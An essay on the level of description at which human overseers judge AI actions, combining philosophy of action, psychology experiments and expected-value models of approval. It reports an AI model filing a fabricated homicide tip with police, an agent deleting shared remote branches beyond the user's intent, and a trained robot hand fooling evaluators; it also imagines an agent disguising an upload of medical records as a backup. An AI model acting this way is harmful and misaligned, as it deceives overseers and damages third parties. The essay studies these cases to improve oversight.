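# At what level of description can human overseers judge an AI's actions?

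## One action, many true descriptions

People oversee an AI system by looking at what it does, or proposes to do, and then rewarding it, allowing it or stopping it. They usually see only a description of the action, such as a command on a screen or a summary of a finished job. Anything an AI does has many true descriptions, and the same person may approve of it under one and object to it under another. Philosophers developed most of the vocabulary for this between the 1950s and the 1970s, using examples about pumps and light switches. The problem became practical once AI systems began to click, type and run commands, because somebody now has to decide which description to show the overseer.

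In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic was running an automated evaluation in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", according to the company's report, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes at length. One of the pages concerned an unsolved homicide and had a tip form, which the model filled in. It wrote that it might have information, that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street mentioned on the page, and that the police should get in touch if this was relevant. The model had seen nobody, and the page contained no description of a perpetrator. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the site was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, and the Philadelphia police knew nothing of the tip until Anthropic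 told them in October. They then found it in the site's records, where it had been marked as spam and had never reached an investigator.

What did the model do? All of these are true:

- It typed text into a web page and clicked a button.
- It submitted a form on a public website.
- It carried out an example task on a randomly selected page.
- It sent a police homicide site a sighting that never happened.

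Each is an act description, a true statement of what an agent is doing. A reviewer who saw only the first description would have no reason to block the action, since agents that browse the web type and click all day. Almost anyone would refuse it under the last. Anthropic's own instructions fell somewhere in between. They barred logins, new accounts, purchases, the entry of personal data and any destructive submission, but they "did not rule out form submissions", according to the report that Bot Mutiny quotes. A reviewer checking the click against that list would have had to ask whether a homicide tip counts as destructive, and a line reading "click: submit" would not have prompted that question. A full keystroke log would have been more useful because it would have included the sentence about the sighting, but the reviewer would still have had to notice that the sentence could not be true,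 coming from a language model. The case shows how much two accurate descriptions of one click can differ, though it is no evidence of how human reviewers vote, since the run was automated.

### Intentional "under a description"

The standard example comes from Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man moves his arm up and down. This works a pump that sends poisoned water to a house, so he is poisoning the people inside. If asked why he is moving his arm, he answers that he is pumping water. If then asked why he is pumping water, he may answer that he is poisoning the household. Each answer gives a new description of the same action and states his intention in doing what the question described. The question "Why?" therefore puts the descriptions in order.

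Some true descriptions do not belong in that order. If the man replies "I did not know I was doing that", then he was doing it, but not intentionally. *Action*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a pumper whose energetic movements scare a squirrel. He does scare the squirrel, but his action is not intentional under that description. Philosophers therefore say, using a phrase from Anscombe, that an action is intentional only "under a description". Whether a language model has intentions in this sense is a harder question, but its actions can have many true descriptions either way.

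Approval seems to work in much the same way. A person who clicks "allow" approves an action under the description they see, but the action goes ahead under all of its descriptions. God and the Good Life's *Anscombe's Intention* says that before blaming someone for breaking a window when they meant to throw a baseball, we have to ask whether they knew, or should have known, that they were also breaking a window. We can ask the same about whoever permitted the throw.

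Moving to a higher-level description of an action does not guarantee that an overseer will reach a better judgment, because each new description can overturn the previous verdict in either direction. Philosophy Talk's *Philosopher of Action* gives a variant of the pump story in which a man's action can be described as putting water in a well, supplying a house, poisoning people or killing Nazis. A listener's opinion of him may improve at the second description, fall sharply at the third and recover at the fourth.

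The list of true descriptions also has no obvious end. In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes*, Davidson (1963) describes a man who comes home, flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. Davidson's view is that the man has done one thing, which can be described in these four ways. The philosopher Joel Feinberg called the general pattern the accordion effect, because a description of what someone did can stretch to include consequences, such as the prowler's alarm, or shrink to the movement of a finger.

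An overseer who has to decide before the click can only predict whether the highest-level descriptions of an action will be true, because they depend on what happens later. *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001) discusses a killing by poison, where the death may come long after the act that caused it. At the moment of the poisoning, nobody can yet truly say that the poisoner has killed anyone. Similarly, "It misled detectives" would be a higher-level description of the police tip than the four above, but it is false because the tip ended up as spam. If someone had passed the tip on and a detective had believed it, the description would have been true, even though the model would have typed exactly the same words.

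### The by-test

The word "by" supplies a rule for calling one description of an action "higher" or "lower" than another. The rule comes out of an argument against Anscombe and Davidson by Alvin Goldman, who denied in 1970 that the pumper performs a single action. As Ulatowski (2008) reports the argument in *How Many Theories of Act Individuation Are There?*, Goldman reasoned that if operating the pump and poisoning the inhabitants were the same action, swapping one phrase for the other should not turn a truth into a falsehood. But it is true that the man replenished the water supply by operating the pump, and false that he replenished it by poisoning the inhabitants. Goldman concluded that different descriptions refer to different actions.

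On Goldman's view, a man who pumps water at noon while smiling performs several pumpings, because pumping, pumping at noon and pumping while smiling are different properties. Anscombe complained that this was like counting the man who wrote *David Copperfield* and the man who wrote *Bleak House* as two men. Her view also has a problem. The pumper moved his hands before he poisoned anyone, so if the moving and the poisoning are one action, he moved his hands before he moved his hands. One reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Anscombe, is that words like "before" and "causes" are sensitive to how the things they connect are described, so one description can't be swapped for the other. Carl Ginet, a philosopher of action, thought the whole dispute was merely verbal.

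Overseers don't need to settle whether "by" connects separate actions or only descriptions of a single action, because both sides can agree that it runs in one direction. This gives the by-test: description A is higher than description B if the agent does A by doing B. A description's level is its place on the resulting scale, which runs from how an action is done (low) to why it is done or what effect it has (high).

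The test gives mostly clear results in the Philadelphia case. The model submitted the form by typing and clicking, and it sent the police an invented sighting by submitting the form. Neither sentence is true in reverse, because the model did not type and click by submitting the form, or submit the form by sending the police a sighting. For the same reason, the test also ranks "it carried out its example task" above "it submitted the form".

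Ranking the example task against the invented sighting is harder. "It carried out its task by sending an invented sighting" sounds right, but "it sent an invented sighting by carrying out its task" is not obviously wrong either. The test does not always put descriptions in a single order. Anscombe's pumper is doing other things with the pump handle while he pumps, and a man who saws a plank also makes a squeaky noise with the saw. The same strokes cut the plank and make the noise, but he does not cut the plank by making the noise, or make the noise by getting the plank cut in two. Some higher-level descriptions of a movement can therefore give its purpose, while others give its other effects. An overseer who has learned an action's purpose may know nothing of those other effects.

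The test also doesn't rank descriptions that differ only by an added detail. Sawing an oak plank and sawing Smith's plank may be the same action, but neither is done by doing the other. Likewise, "it submitted a form to the police" adds a fact to "it submitted a form" but is not a higher-level description. A low-level description can be rich in detail, while "it completed the task" is about as high-level as descriptions get and conveys almost nothing.

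### Level, grain and wording

Two other features of a description are easy to confuse with its level. Grain is the number of pieces into which someone cuts the action before judging it. A reviewer could give one verdict on the model's whole visit to the police page, or separate verdicts on opening the page, filling each box and pressing the button. Whatever receives a single judgment is a step, and a step can be as small as one command or as large as a whole plan. Grain and level vary independently, as the police case shows:

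| | Low level (how) | High level (why, or with what effect) |
|---|---|---|
| **Coarse grain: one verdict on the visit** | Opened a page, typed text, clicked a button | Sent police an invented sighting |
| **Fine grain: a verdict on one piece of it** | Typed a sentence into a text box | Added a made-up sighting to a homicide tip |

Whoever designs a review has to choose the size of a step, because actions do not come already divided into steps. Most philosophers have held that there must be "basic" actions, which a person does without doing them by doing anything else, such as raising a finger. Michael Thompson disputes this with the example of someone pushing a stone from one point to another. The person also pushed it halfway, and before that a quarter of the way, and each shorter push seems as intentional as the long one. If Thompson is right, there is no smallest action at which a reviewer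 must stop dividing. Even if he is wrong, a unit as small as a finger movement is useless for reviewing software.

Reviewers may also divide up actions differently than the designer expects. Ulatowski tested how ordinary people count actions, a question philosophers had mostly answered from their own intuitions. People's answers seemed to depend on whether the action's consequences were good or bad. The experiment didn't involve AI, and counting actions is different from approving them, but the finding is a reason to doubt that people divide up an action before they evaluate it.

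Two descriptions differ only in wording when they give the same facts at the same level and grain. A rough check is whether somebody who already believed the first would learn anything from the second. Some published accounts of the Philadelphia tip differ only in wording, while others differ in the facts they give. Sinkewicz (2026) put a fabricated eyewitness account in the headline, *Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account, submits false murder tip*, while Bot Mutiny wrote that the model submitted "an invented tip". Anyone who knew what the form contained would learn little from reading one after the other, though "fabricates" sounds much worse. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) gave the act its own category, "submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have". That label is milder, but it also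 leaves out the police and the falsehood, and a reader who then saw the headline would learn about both.

A reviewer may accept an action under one description and reject it under another. If the descriptions differ only in wording, the reviewer has learned nothing new, so at least one verdict must be wrong. Psychologists call this kind of shift a framing effect. If the descriptions differ in level, the second verdict may be better informed. An experiment that changes wording and level together cannot show which explanation is correct.

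### Three kinds of oversight

An overseer is a person who decides whether to reward, permit or block what an AI does. The overseer may be a contractor who scores a model's answers during training, or a programmer responding to a permission prompt, a request to allow one specific command before it runs. Overseers judge different things in different arrangements, and a driving lesson can illustrate the three that matter here.

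In outcome-based oversight, the overseer judges only the final result, like a driving instructor who waits at the destination and checks the car for dents. A learner who ran two red lights but happened not to crash would pass.

In process-based oversight, the overseer judges the steps the learner took as well as the result. A driving instructor, for example, sits in the passenger seat and marks each turn and each glance in the mirror, so the learner loses marks for running a red light even if the car isn't damaged.

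In approval-based oversight, a person rewards or allows an action because they judge it good, either before seeing its results or regardless of them. For example, when a learner driver asks whether to overtake, the instructor answers based on what is visible through the windshield. If the instructor says yes, overtaking counts as the right move even if the trip later goes badly. Some researchers have proposed building AI agents whose aim is to take whichever action their overseer would rate most highly.

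The last two overlap, since an instructor who approves each maneuver is doing both. They also share a weakness, which is that they depend more than outcome-based oversight does on how an action is described. An overseer judging a step, or an action whose results are not yet known, has to rely on some description of it, whereas anyone can find a dent in the car, however the learner describes the drive. But relying on outcomes alone does little to solve this problem, as the police tip shows. Nobody acted on the tip, and Anthropic described the real-world impact of this and the other cases it had identified as "minimal". The Philadelphia police still objected to a company's system "submitting false information to law enforcement", a description of the act that is true whether or not anyone believed the tip.

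Someone therefore has to choose a description, and the question is at which levels people's verdicts match the ones they would give if they were fully informed, meaning that they knew every true description relevant to the action, including its effects. Neither the lowest nor the highest level is obviously best. An overseer can often check a low-level description against the record but may not see the action's significance from it. A high-level description makes the significance plain, but the overseer may have to take someone's word that it is true. Researchers have measured some of the resulting errors in people overseeing AI. Other errors are only predicted so far, from experiments in which people judged themselves or one another, and these predictions deserve less confidence. The oldest of those experiments study how a person settles on one description of what is going on before reaching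 any verdict, a process psychologists call action identification.

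## How people decide what an agent is doing

The psychologists Robin Vallacher and Daniel Wegner developed the theory of action identification in the early 1980s. Their examples were things people do themselves, such as eating, cooking and getting married. An overseer watches someone or something else act, so applying the theory to oversight requires further argument.

### Three principles

People do what they think they are doing, according to Wegner, Vallacher and colleagues (1984) in *The Emergence of Action*. If you interrupt a woman at lunch and ask what she is doing, she might say "chewing", "gaining weight" or "overcoming boredom". All three could be true, and she may know it, but the theory's first principle is that one description dominates a person's thinking and guides how they continue the action. A phone call from a friend may end the meal if she sees it as overcoming boredom,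 but probably won't if she sees it as gaining weight before a boxing match.

The second principle is that when a higher and a lower description of an action are both available, people usually adopt the higher one, because it tells them more about what is at stake. A gambler who might be winning a million dollars would be shortsighted to think of the action only as throwing dice. Wegner and colleagues, citing Goldman, rank descriptions with what amounts to the by-test. A person cleans the house by washing the floors, and prepares for guests by cleaning the house, so "preparing for guests" is the highest of the three descriptions.

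The third principle is that people return to a lower-level description when an action is difficult. An inexperienced cook making a meal will soon be thinking about boiling water, or even finding the kettle. Once the water is on, the cook tends to return to thinking about making the meal. People therefore move between levels as they work, and tend toward the highest level at which they can still complete the action.

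Wegner and other colleagues tested the third principle in 1983 by asking some people to eat Cheetos with their fingers and others to eat them with chopsticks. Both groups managed, but the chopstick users were more inclined to describe what they had done as chewing or putting food in their mouths, while the others were more inclined to describe it as reducing hunger and getting nutrition.

In a similar experiment for the 1984 paper, the researchers gave 32 students coffee in either an ordinary cup or one fastened to the top of a tin can full of rocks, which stood about 20 centimeters high and weighed half a kilogram. Each student then rated how well 30 descriptions fitted drinking coffee. Low-level descriptions such as "swallowing" made up 55% of the relevant ratings among students with the awkward cup and 43% among the rest. "Promoting my caffeine habit" made up 8% among students with the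 awkward cup and 12% among the rest.

Potts and Carlson (2022), in *What am I doing?*, had people memorize sequences of letters and report them by moving a cursor onto targets, a task modeled on typing. They made the movements harder by shrinking the targets, and the remembering harder by changing the sequences. Both kinds of difficulty affected how people identified the action and how much control they felt, though some results differed from those of earlier studies. Another laboratory has therefore found that difficulty changes how people describe an action, but the rule that people describe harder actions at a lower level may be too simple when a task can be hard at more than one level.

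Under this theory, people can also be wrong about what is going on. An act description is true by definition, but the description that dominates a person's thinking only has to be believed. The best-known experiments in this line of work tried to get people to settle on a false description.

### Emergence

Suppose a man leaving for work finds the front door stuck. For a moment he thinks of himself as just opening a door. When it gives way and cool air rushes in, he may decide that he is letting in fresh air, and he might then open a window too. Wegner and colleagues call this shift emergence. A person absorbed in the details of an action loses track of its original, larger meaning. Because low-level descriptions are dull and unsatisfying, the person adopts the next larger meaning that comes along, which may have little to do with the original.

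Telephone interviews suggest that something like this happens around weddings. A month beforehand, people agreed strongly that in getting married they were "expressing my love". People interviewed the day before described it as hiring a photographer, getting a special outfit and saying vows. A month after the wedding, people used these detailed descriptions less and a new high-level one, which the researchers labeled "getting problems", more. The theory predicts this sequence, but the interviews can't show that thinking about details such as photographers caused the change, since a month of marriage could also have produced it.

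In the college experiment, Wegner and colleagues tried to isolate the cause. They randomly assigned 61 students to list either things they did as part of going to college, such as taking notes, or things they did as a result of going, such as preparing for a career. Every student then read a short article that the researchers had invented and attributed to *The New York Times*. Half read that college graduates have more sex than similar people who never attended, and enjoy it more. The other half read the opposite. The students then answered three questions about how far they believed the article, which gave a combined score from 3 to 21.

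| Average belief in the article | Listed results of college | Listed details of college |
|---|---|---|
| College improves your sex life | 10.9 | 11.9 |
| College impairs your sex life | 8.3 | 11.4 |

Students who had listed details believed the article more, whichever version they read, though most of the difference came from the version in which college does harm. If the kind of list had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise about 3% of the time (F(1,57) = 4.99). On average, even the students who had listed details scored no higher than 12, the midpoint of the scale, so they were less skeptical than the others but did not believe the article.

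Wegner and colleagues also raise a second explanation for the result. Students who had just written down what college was for may have felt committed to those answers, and so resisted a new one. If so, the difference between the groups came from thinking about purposes, and thinking about details had no effect. A third group that made no list could have helped show which explanation was right, but the experiment didn't include one.

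The second experiment avoided the problem by dropping the lists. Forty students who drank coffee every day received decaffeinated coffee in either an ordinary cup or the cup on the can of rocks. They then filled in one of two leading questionnaires. One asked how certain they were of 17 statements implying that coffee makes people seek stimulation, including that it made them enjoy loud, exciting music. The other implied that coffee makes people avoid stimulation. Finally, each student put on headphones and adjusted some music to a comfortable volume, while the experimenter secretly recorded the setting on a scale from 1 to 7.

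Among students with the awkward cup, those who had read about seeking stimulation chose an average volume of 5.47, and those who had read about avoiding it chose 4.03. Students with ordinary cups went slightly the other way, at 4.22 and 5.20, though that difference could easily have been chance. The awkward cup therefore seems to have made students more suggestible about what their coffee drinking amounted to, and they acted on the suggestion. The evidence that it changed their beliefs was weaker. Students with the awkward cup were somewhat more certain of the statement about music, but the difference fell short of statistical significance. Each group also had only 8 to 13 people.

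Wegner and colleagues expected emergence to be strongest in people who know an action well. A practiced smoker rarely thinks about the movements of smoking, and telling him that he is "killing himself" has little effect because he already has a high-level description of the act. Drawing his attention to the details might loosen that description enough for another to replace it. A novice is already thinking about the details and may readily adopt a new meaning, but loses it at the next difficulty.

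### From the person acting to the person watching

An action can be hard to perform but easy for an observer to understand, or the reverse. A violinist who struggles with a passage has to think about her fingers, but a listener doesn't. A programmer may find an AI agent's commands hard to follow even though the agent runs them without trouble. For observers, then, the third principle could concern either how hard the action is to perform or how hard it is to understand. The original experiments don't show which, because they only studied people performing actions.

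Experiments on observers suggest that the level at which they describe an action depends partly on what they think of the agent. Kozak, Marsh and Wegner (2006), in *What do I think you're doing?*, found that people who credited someone with more thought and intention also described that person's actions at a higher level. Both were higher for a person they liked and lower for a person suffering misfortune. However, asking people to take the other person's perspective raised the level of their descriptions without changing how much thought and intention they attributed to that person.

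In another of these experiments, participants described good actions at a higher level than bad ones when they liked the person, and did the reverse when they disliked the person. To give an invented example, someone might say that a friend who brought them soup was looking after them, and that a friend who forgot their birthday didn't check a calendar. If an enemy did the same things, they might say that the enemy brought soup and showed contempt. If observers do this, their existing opinion of an agent affects how they describe its action, and they then judge the action from that description. An overseer who used "what the agent did" to decide whether to trust it would be relying partly on trust they already had.

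Researchers have also studied where observers think one action stops and the next starts. In 1973 the psychologist Darren Newtson introduced a method in which people watch a film and mark the boundaries between units that seem meaningful to them. Killingsworth, Saylor and Levin (2011) explain in *Analyzing Action for Agents with Varying Cognitive Capacities* that people can divide the film finely or coarsely. Someone dividing a film of dishwashing finely might mark a boundary each time the washer grasps the scrubber, picks up a dish, scrubs it, rinses it or puts it in the rack. Someone dividing it coarsely might mark a boundary only when each dish reaches the rack.

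People tend to mark coarse boundaries where somebody completes a goal and fine ones where a movement ends, so coarse grain often goes with a high level of description and fine grain with a low one, but not always. *Validating Measures of Mental Abstraction*, which tested seven measures on 2,225 people, found that telling people to think abstractly or concretely made no substantial difference to how they divided up an action. Dividing an agent's work into small steps therefore doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will think about it at a low level.

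People's beliefs about intention affect how they divide what they see into units. In a 2004 experiment that Killingsworth and colleagues describe, Jeffrey Zacks showed two groups the same kind of random movement of shapes. Viewers who were told that the shapes represented people moving around a room divided the film into fewer, larger units. Those who were told that the movements were random marked more boundaries and placed them at particular features of the motion.

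Killingsworth and colleagues studied what people expect a machine to notice. They asked 20 students to divide two videos of a woman tidying a room, each about 50 seconds long, into the units that a particular observer would understand most easily. For an 18-year-old called John, the students marked an average of 4.5 boundaries, mostly where the woman finished something she was trying to do. For a machine, they marked an average of 9.0, which followed the movements of her arms more closely. Naming the machine OSCAR and calling it "him" made no detectable difference. In a second experiment, when the researchers described a robot with a minimal understanding of how human actions relate to objects and past experience, people divided the videos much as they did for a human.

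That study reversed the roles in oversight by having a machine watch a human, but it shows that people associate fine units with a lack of insight into goals, and that a sentence about what a machine understands can remove the association. By the same reasoning, a programmer who regards an agent as a script might see a list of commands where a colleague sees an attempt to fix the login page.

Kim and Duhachek (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Persuasion*, more directly addressed whether people see AI at a lower level than humans. They reasoned that people think artificial agents have no goals of their own, and so pay more attention to how these agents do things than to why. In one experiment, summarized in Boston University's *Artificial intelligence and persuasion* (2020), visitors to a website read advice on sunscreen from a human doctor or from IBM's Watson. Some of the advice was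 about how to use sunscreen, such as applying it half an hour before going out, and the rest was about why to use it, such as to keep one's skin healthy. Watson's advice about how to use sunscreen made people more willing to use it than its advice about why, while the kind of advice made no difference when it came from the human doctor.

Kim and Duhachek ran several such studies, with 1,668 participants in all, but they measured how people responded to advice, not whether people would approve something Watson did. The effect also depended on how far people believed that an artificial agent could learn from its surroundings, since learning conflicts with how people ordinarily think of machines. The result may therefore not apply to current agents, which state what they are trying to do and change course when something fails. People may well describe such an agent as they would a colleague.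 Describing a robot in mental terms can also affect how people assign blame. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* (2025) found that people held a robot described this way more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones.

### Distance and abstraction

Kim and Duhachek took the terms "how" and "why" from construal level theory, which Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed from the late 1990s. According to the theory, people think more abstractly about things that are psychologically distant, meaning far off in time or space, happening to someone unlike themselves, or unlikely to happen. For example, people might think of a vacation next summer as a chance to see the world, but the day before they leave, they might think about finding their passports.

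If this were right, someone approving a plan that an agent will carry out next month, on a server on another continent, would tend to think about the plan's purpose. The same person approving a command about to run on their own laptop would think about its mechanics. A company could then change the level at which its reviewers judge actions just by changing when it asks them.

Researchers have published hundreds of experiments on the theory, and a 2015 meta-analysis found a medium-sized effect of distance on abstraction. But most of the studies were small, and a later reanalysis that corrected for publication bias estimated the effect to be near zero. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, with 11,775 participants at 78 laboratories in 27 countries and regions.

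They measured abstraction with the Behavior Identification Form, a questionnaire that Vallacher and Wegner published in 1989. It names everyday actions and offers two descriptions of each. For "locking a door", the choice is between "putting a key in the lock" and the higher-level "securing the house". The more high-level descriptions a person picks, the more abstractly the person is supposed to be thinking. The table gives the difference between the "far" and "near" groups in standard deviations, where a positive number agrees with the theory.

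| Distance | Near or far condition | Original study | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Acting tomorrow or next year | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Space | A new home nearby or in a distant city | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Social | A similar or a dissimilar person acting | none suitable | −0.27 |
| Likelihood | Helping with a move that was 95% or 5% likely | none suitable | 0.03 |

Time had the largest effect in the predicted direction. People who imagined acting next year picked an average of 9.41 high-level descriptions out of 19, and people who imagined acting tomorrow picked 9.09. The original study, with 32 participants, found a gap more than ten times as large.

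The odd result for social distance seems to come from how positive the descriptions sound. When Calderon and colleagues asked other people to rate the options on the questionnaire, they rated the high-level ones as more positive by about 0.7 standard deviations. "Securing the house", for example, sounds better than "putting a key in the lock". The effect of social distance vanished once the researchers controlled for positivity, so participants seem to have chosen the nicer description for a person who resembled them. The same habit might explain some of what Kozak, Marsh and Wegner found about liked and disliked people, since observers may choose a description because it suits their feelings about a person, not because of its level.

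In a reply defending the theory, *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* argues that the project included many inattentive participants and people answering in a non-native language, that some translations lost the intended meaning, and that the manipulations of distance were weak or confusing. It also argues that the checks on those manipulations measured the wrong thing, because Calderon and colleagues had asked participants to rate the distance in an experiment other than the one they had just done. The reply includes a reanalysis of some of the project's data and a new study, both of which found an effect of temporal distance. A second commentary, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, also questions parts of the design and measurement, but focuses less on judging success or failure than on how psychologists should revise theories as evidence comes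 in.

Some of these objections are reasonable, but inattention doesn't explain much. About 17% of participants failed a question about what they had just read, and the estimate for time stayed at 0.08 when they were excluded. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) also repeated 20 published studies, chosen at random from the literature, with 6,513 participants in total, and 19 failed to replicate. Distance may affect abstraction under some conditions researchers haven't yet identified, but the evidence is too weak to justify designing a review process around it.

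Research on whether abstraction makes moral verdicts harsher is also inconclusive. An influential 2008 paper found that people judged both wrongdoing and virtue more strongly when the acts were distant. Gong and Medin (2012), in *Construal levels and moral judgment*, found the opposite, with more extreme judgments when people were thinking concretely. Žeželj and Jokić then ran four larger studies, reported in *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment*. Their results agreed with the 2008 paper on social distance but showed no systematic effect of distance in time. These studies therefore give no good basis for predicting whether an overseer who thinks about purposes will be stricter or more lenient than one who thinks about commands.

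Emergence could be real, but the evidence for it is of a kind that has often failed to replicate. The difference in the college experiment, which had 61 participants, works out at a little under 0.6 standard deviations. The original study of spatial distance was similar, with 68 participants and an effect of 0.55 standard deviations, and that effect almost disappeared when Calderon and colleagues repeated the study. Nobody seems to have made a comparable attempt to repeat the college or coffee experiments.

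One finding from the same research is much more robust. When researchers directly told people to think about why or how they would do something, their answers on the Behavior Identification Form shifted by 1.42 standard deviations. This is partly expected, since the form asks people to choose between a "how" and a "why", but it means a simple instruction can move people from one level to another.

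### Predictions for overseers

No one in these experiments oversaw an AI agent, so the following are predictions, ordered roughly from best supported to least.

Prediction 1 is that reviewers will describe a command at a higher level if the review form asks "What is this command for?" and at a lower level if it asks "What will this command do to the files?" Scheduling the review a week ahead will have little effect on the level. The prediction doesn't cover which question leads to better decisions.

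**The second prediction is that reviewers will divide the same log differently depending on what they think produced it.** They will see many small operations if they think a fixed script ran the commands, but a few large ones if they think an agent was pursuing a goal. In the second case, they may also overlook an operation that doesn't fit. Zacks's study of moving shapes supports this prediction, and the study of John and OSCAR supports it less directly.

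**The third prediction is that reviewers who like an agent will describe its successes by their purpose and its failures by their mechanics.** When it succeeds, they will say that it fixed the checkout page, and when it fails, that a command returned the wrong value. Reviewers who distrust the agent will do the reverse, saying that it changed some lines of code when it succeeds and that it broke the checkout page when it fails. Kozak, Marsh and Wegner found this pattern in judgments of people, but it is unclear whether users feel strongly enough about software to produce it.

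**Prediction 4: reviewers will look at details after something goes wrong, and much less when everything runs smoothly.** This extends the third principle from actors to observers. An error message makes a reviewer ask what the agent typed, but while commands succeed, the reviewer can go on thinking "it's setting up the database". Harmful actions often run without errors. The form on the Philadelphia police site accepted the false tip, so nothing would have prompted a reviewer waiting for a technical failure to read it.

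**Prediction 5: how overseers describe their own job will affect how they do it.** The theory applies directly here because reviewing is itself an action. Someone who clicks "allow" forty times in an afternoon could describe the job as protecting customer data or as keeping the agent moving. An unclear command is a reason to stop if the job is protecting data, but a delay if the job is keeping the agent moving. People tend to lose the description they began with when absorbed in details, so a reviewer might start the afternoon with the first description and end it with the second.

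**Prediction 6: a reviewer focused on individual commands will readily accept the agent's own summary of their purpose.** Suppose a reviewer has spent ten minutes working out that a series of commands copies a folder, compresses it and uploads it to an outside server. The agent then reports that it has "backed up the project". The summary supplies the larger meaning the reviewer was missing, and it sounds like ordinary good practice. It might even be true, yet omit that the folder held customers' medical records. If emergence works as Wegner and colleagues describe, the effort spent on the commands would make the reviewer more likely to accept the summary, and experienced programmers would be at least as susceptible as beginners.

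This last prediction has the most serious consequences, but it rests on two small experiments about people's own actions. Reviewers might also accept summaries because they are short of time or have found earlier summaries accurate. A fair test would give every reviewer the same commands and the same misleading summary. One group would first write down what each command does, another would write down what the task is supposed to achieve, and a third would write nothing. Emergence predicts that the first group will accept the summary more often than the third. If the only difference is that the second group accepts it less often, the commitment explanation of the college experiment is the better one, and the useful precaution is to have reviewers write down a task's purpose before they see the agent's summary.

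## What a description leaves out, and what approval then rewards

A reviewer who reasons perfectly about a description can still approve a harmful action, because the description fits many possible actions and the agent will carry out only one of them.

For example, "delete the stale branches" can accurately describe deletions with very different consequences. Programmers keep separate lines of work, called branches, in a version control system such as Git. A branch can exist as a local copy on one programmer's computer and as a remote copy on a server that the whole team shares. Once someone has merged a branch, its changes are part of the main version, so deleting the branch loses little. If nobody has merged it, deleting the remote copy can destroy months of a colleague's work.

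Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case adapted from the company's incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the remote branches, picked out those matching a pattern and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the local copies.

### Rating a group of actions

Let V(a) be the value that a fully informed overseer would give to an action a, and let D(a) be the description the overseer actually gets. All the actions that share a description d form a group. The overseer can't tell them apart, so they all get the same rating, and a reasonable choice is the expected value of the group:

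R(d) = E[V(a) | D(a) = d]

In other words, the overseer thinks of the actions that would fit the description, multiplies the value of each by the probability that the agent will do that one, and adds up the results. Here is the calculation for "delete the stale branches", with invented numbers:

| What the agent might do | Value | Believed probability | Value × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete local copies only | 10 | 90% | 9.00 |
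| Delete remote copies of merged branches | 6 | 8% | 0.48 |
| Delete remote copies of unmerged branches | −100 | 2% | −2.00 |
| **Whole group** | | | **7.48** |

The agent could instead list the branches and ask which ones to delete. That is safe but takes up the user's time, so it scores, say, 5. The deletion scores 7.48, so the overseer approves it. This is sensible given those beliefs, but it leaves little margin for error. Asking would be better if the probability of losing unmerged work were above about 4.3%, with the increase taken from the probability of the harmless local version.

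Now the description also specifies whether the remote copy will change. "Delete the stale branches on this computer" covers only the harmless version and scores 10. "Delete the stale branches on the shared server" covers the other two, which become 80% and 20% likely, so it scores 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × (−100) = −15.2. The overseer approves the local deletion, refuses the remote one and has the agent ask instead.

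Knowing this one fact raises the average result from 7.48 to 9.5, if the agent proposes each version as often as the overseer expects. That is nearly all the benefit of knowing everything, which would raise the average to 9.58 because the overseer would also let the agent delete merged remote branches.

Many other facts would not help the overseer tell which version the agent has in mind. The overseer might learn how many branches there are, who created them or how long the command will take. If those facts are equally likely under every version, the rating stays at 7.48, even if the overseer reads a full page of them in addition to the original four-word description.

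### When the agent chooses differently than the overseer expects

R(d) is the right average only if the agent chooses each action in the group as often as the overseer thinks it does. Training on these ratings gives the agent no reason to match those frequencies, because every action in the group earns the same reward. Something else determines which one it carries out, such as which command is simplest or what it learned in earlier training. The agent might also make an honest mistake. Anthropic mentions agents that wrongly assume a branch is their own.

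In the worst case, the agent always proposes to delete unmerged remote work. An overseer who keeps approving "delete the stale branches" then gets −100 every time, while still expecting an average of 7.48.

Showing the reviewer the raw command might seem to solve this. A Git command that deletes a remote branch names the server, so the important fact is on the screen. But the reviewer has to notice it and understand what it means. Suppose they recognize the danger with probability q. When they do, they refuse and the agent asks, which is worth 5. When they don't, the team loses its work. The average result is

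5q − 100(1 − q) = 105q − 100

A reviewer who catches the danger 90% of the time averages −5.5, and one who catches it 95% of the time averages −0.25. Even at 99%, the average is 3.95, which is lower than the 5 a reviewer would get by refusing every request without reading it. A reviewer who sees only an accurate label, "changes the shared server: yes", refuses every time and gets that 5.

The command contains more information than the label, but anyone who sometimes misreads commands will make worse decisions from the command than from the label. The distinctions a description makes obvious therefore matter more than the amount of detail it contains. The label must still be accurate, which is harder to guarantee if the agent writes it.

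Someone also has to work out in advance which distinctions a description should show. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic's instructions didn't separate true statements to the police from false ones, so the tip was grouped with an ordinary contact form.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Researchers ran into this problem in 2017 while training a simulated robot hand to grasp objects. People watched pairs of short video clips and picked the better one, and the system learned to do what they preferred. This was an early version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which companies later used to train chatbots. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot learned to hold its hand in front of the object, which looked like a successful grasp from the camera's angle. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene,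 which made it easier for evaluators to judge depth.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) develops a general theory of such failures. In its model, the agent sees everything that happens, while the evaluator sees only an observation, such as a video or a log. The evaluator has beliefs about which events could have produced the observation, and rates the observation by the average value of those events. This is the formula for R(d), with an observation in place of a description.

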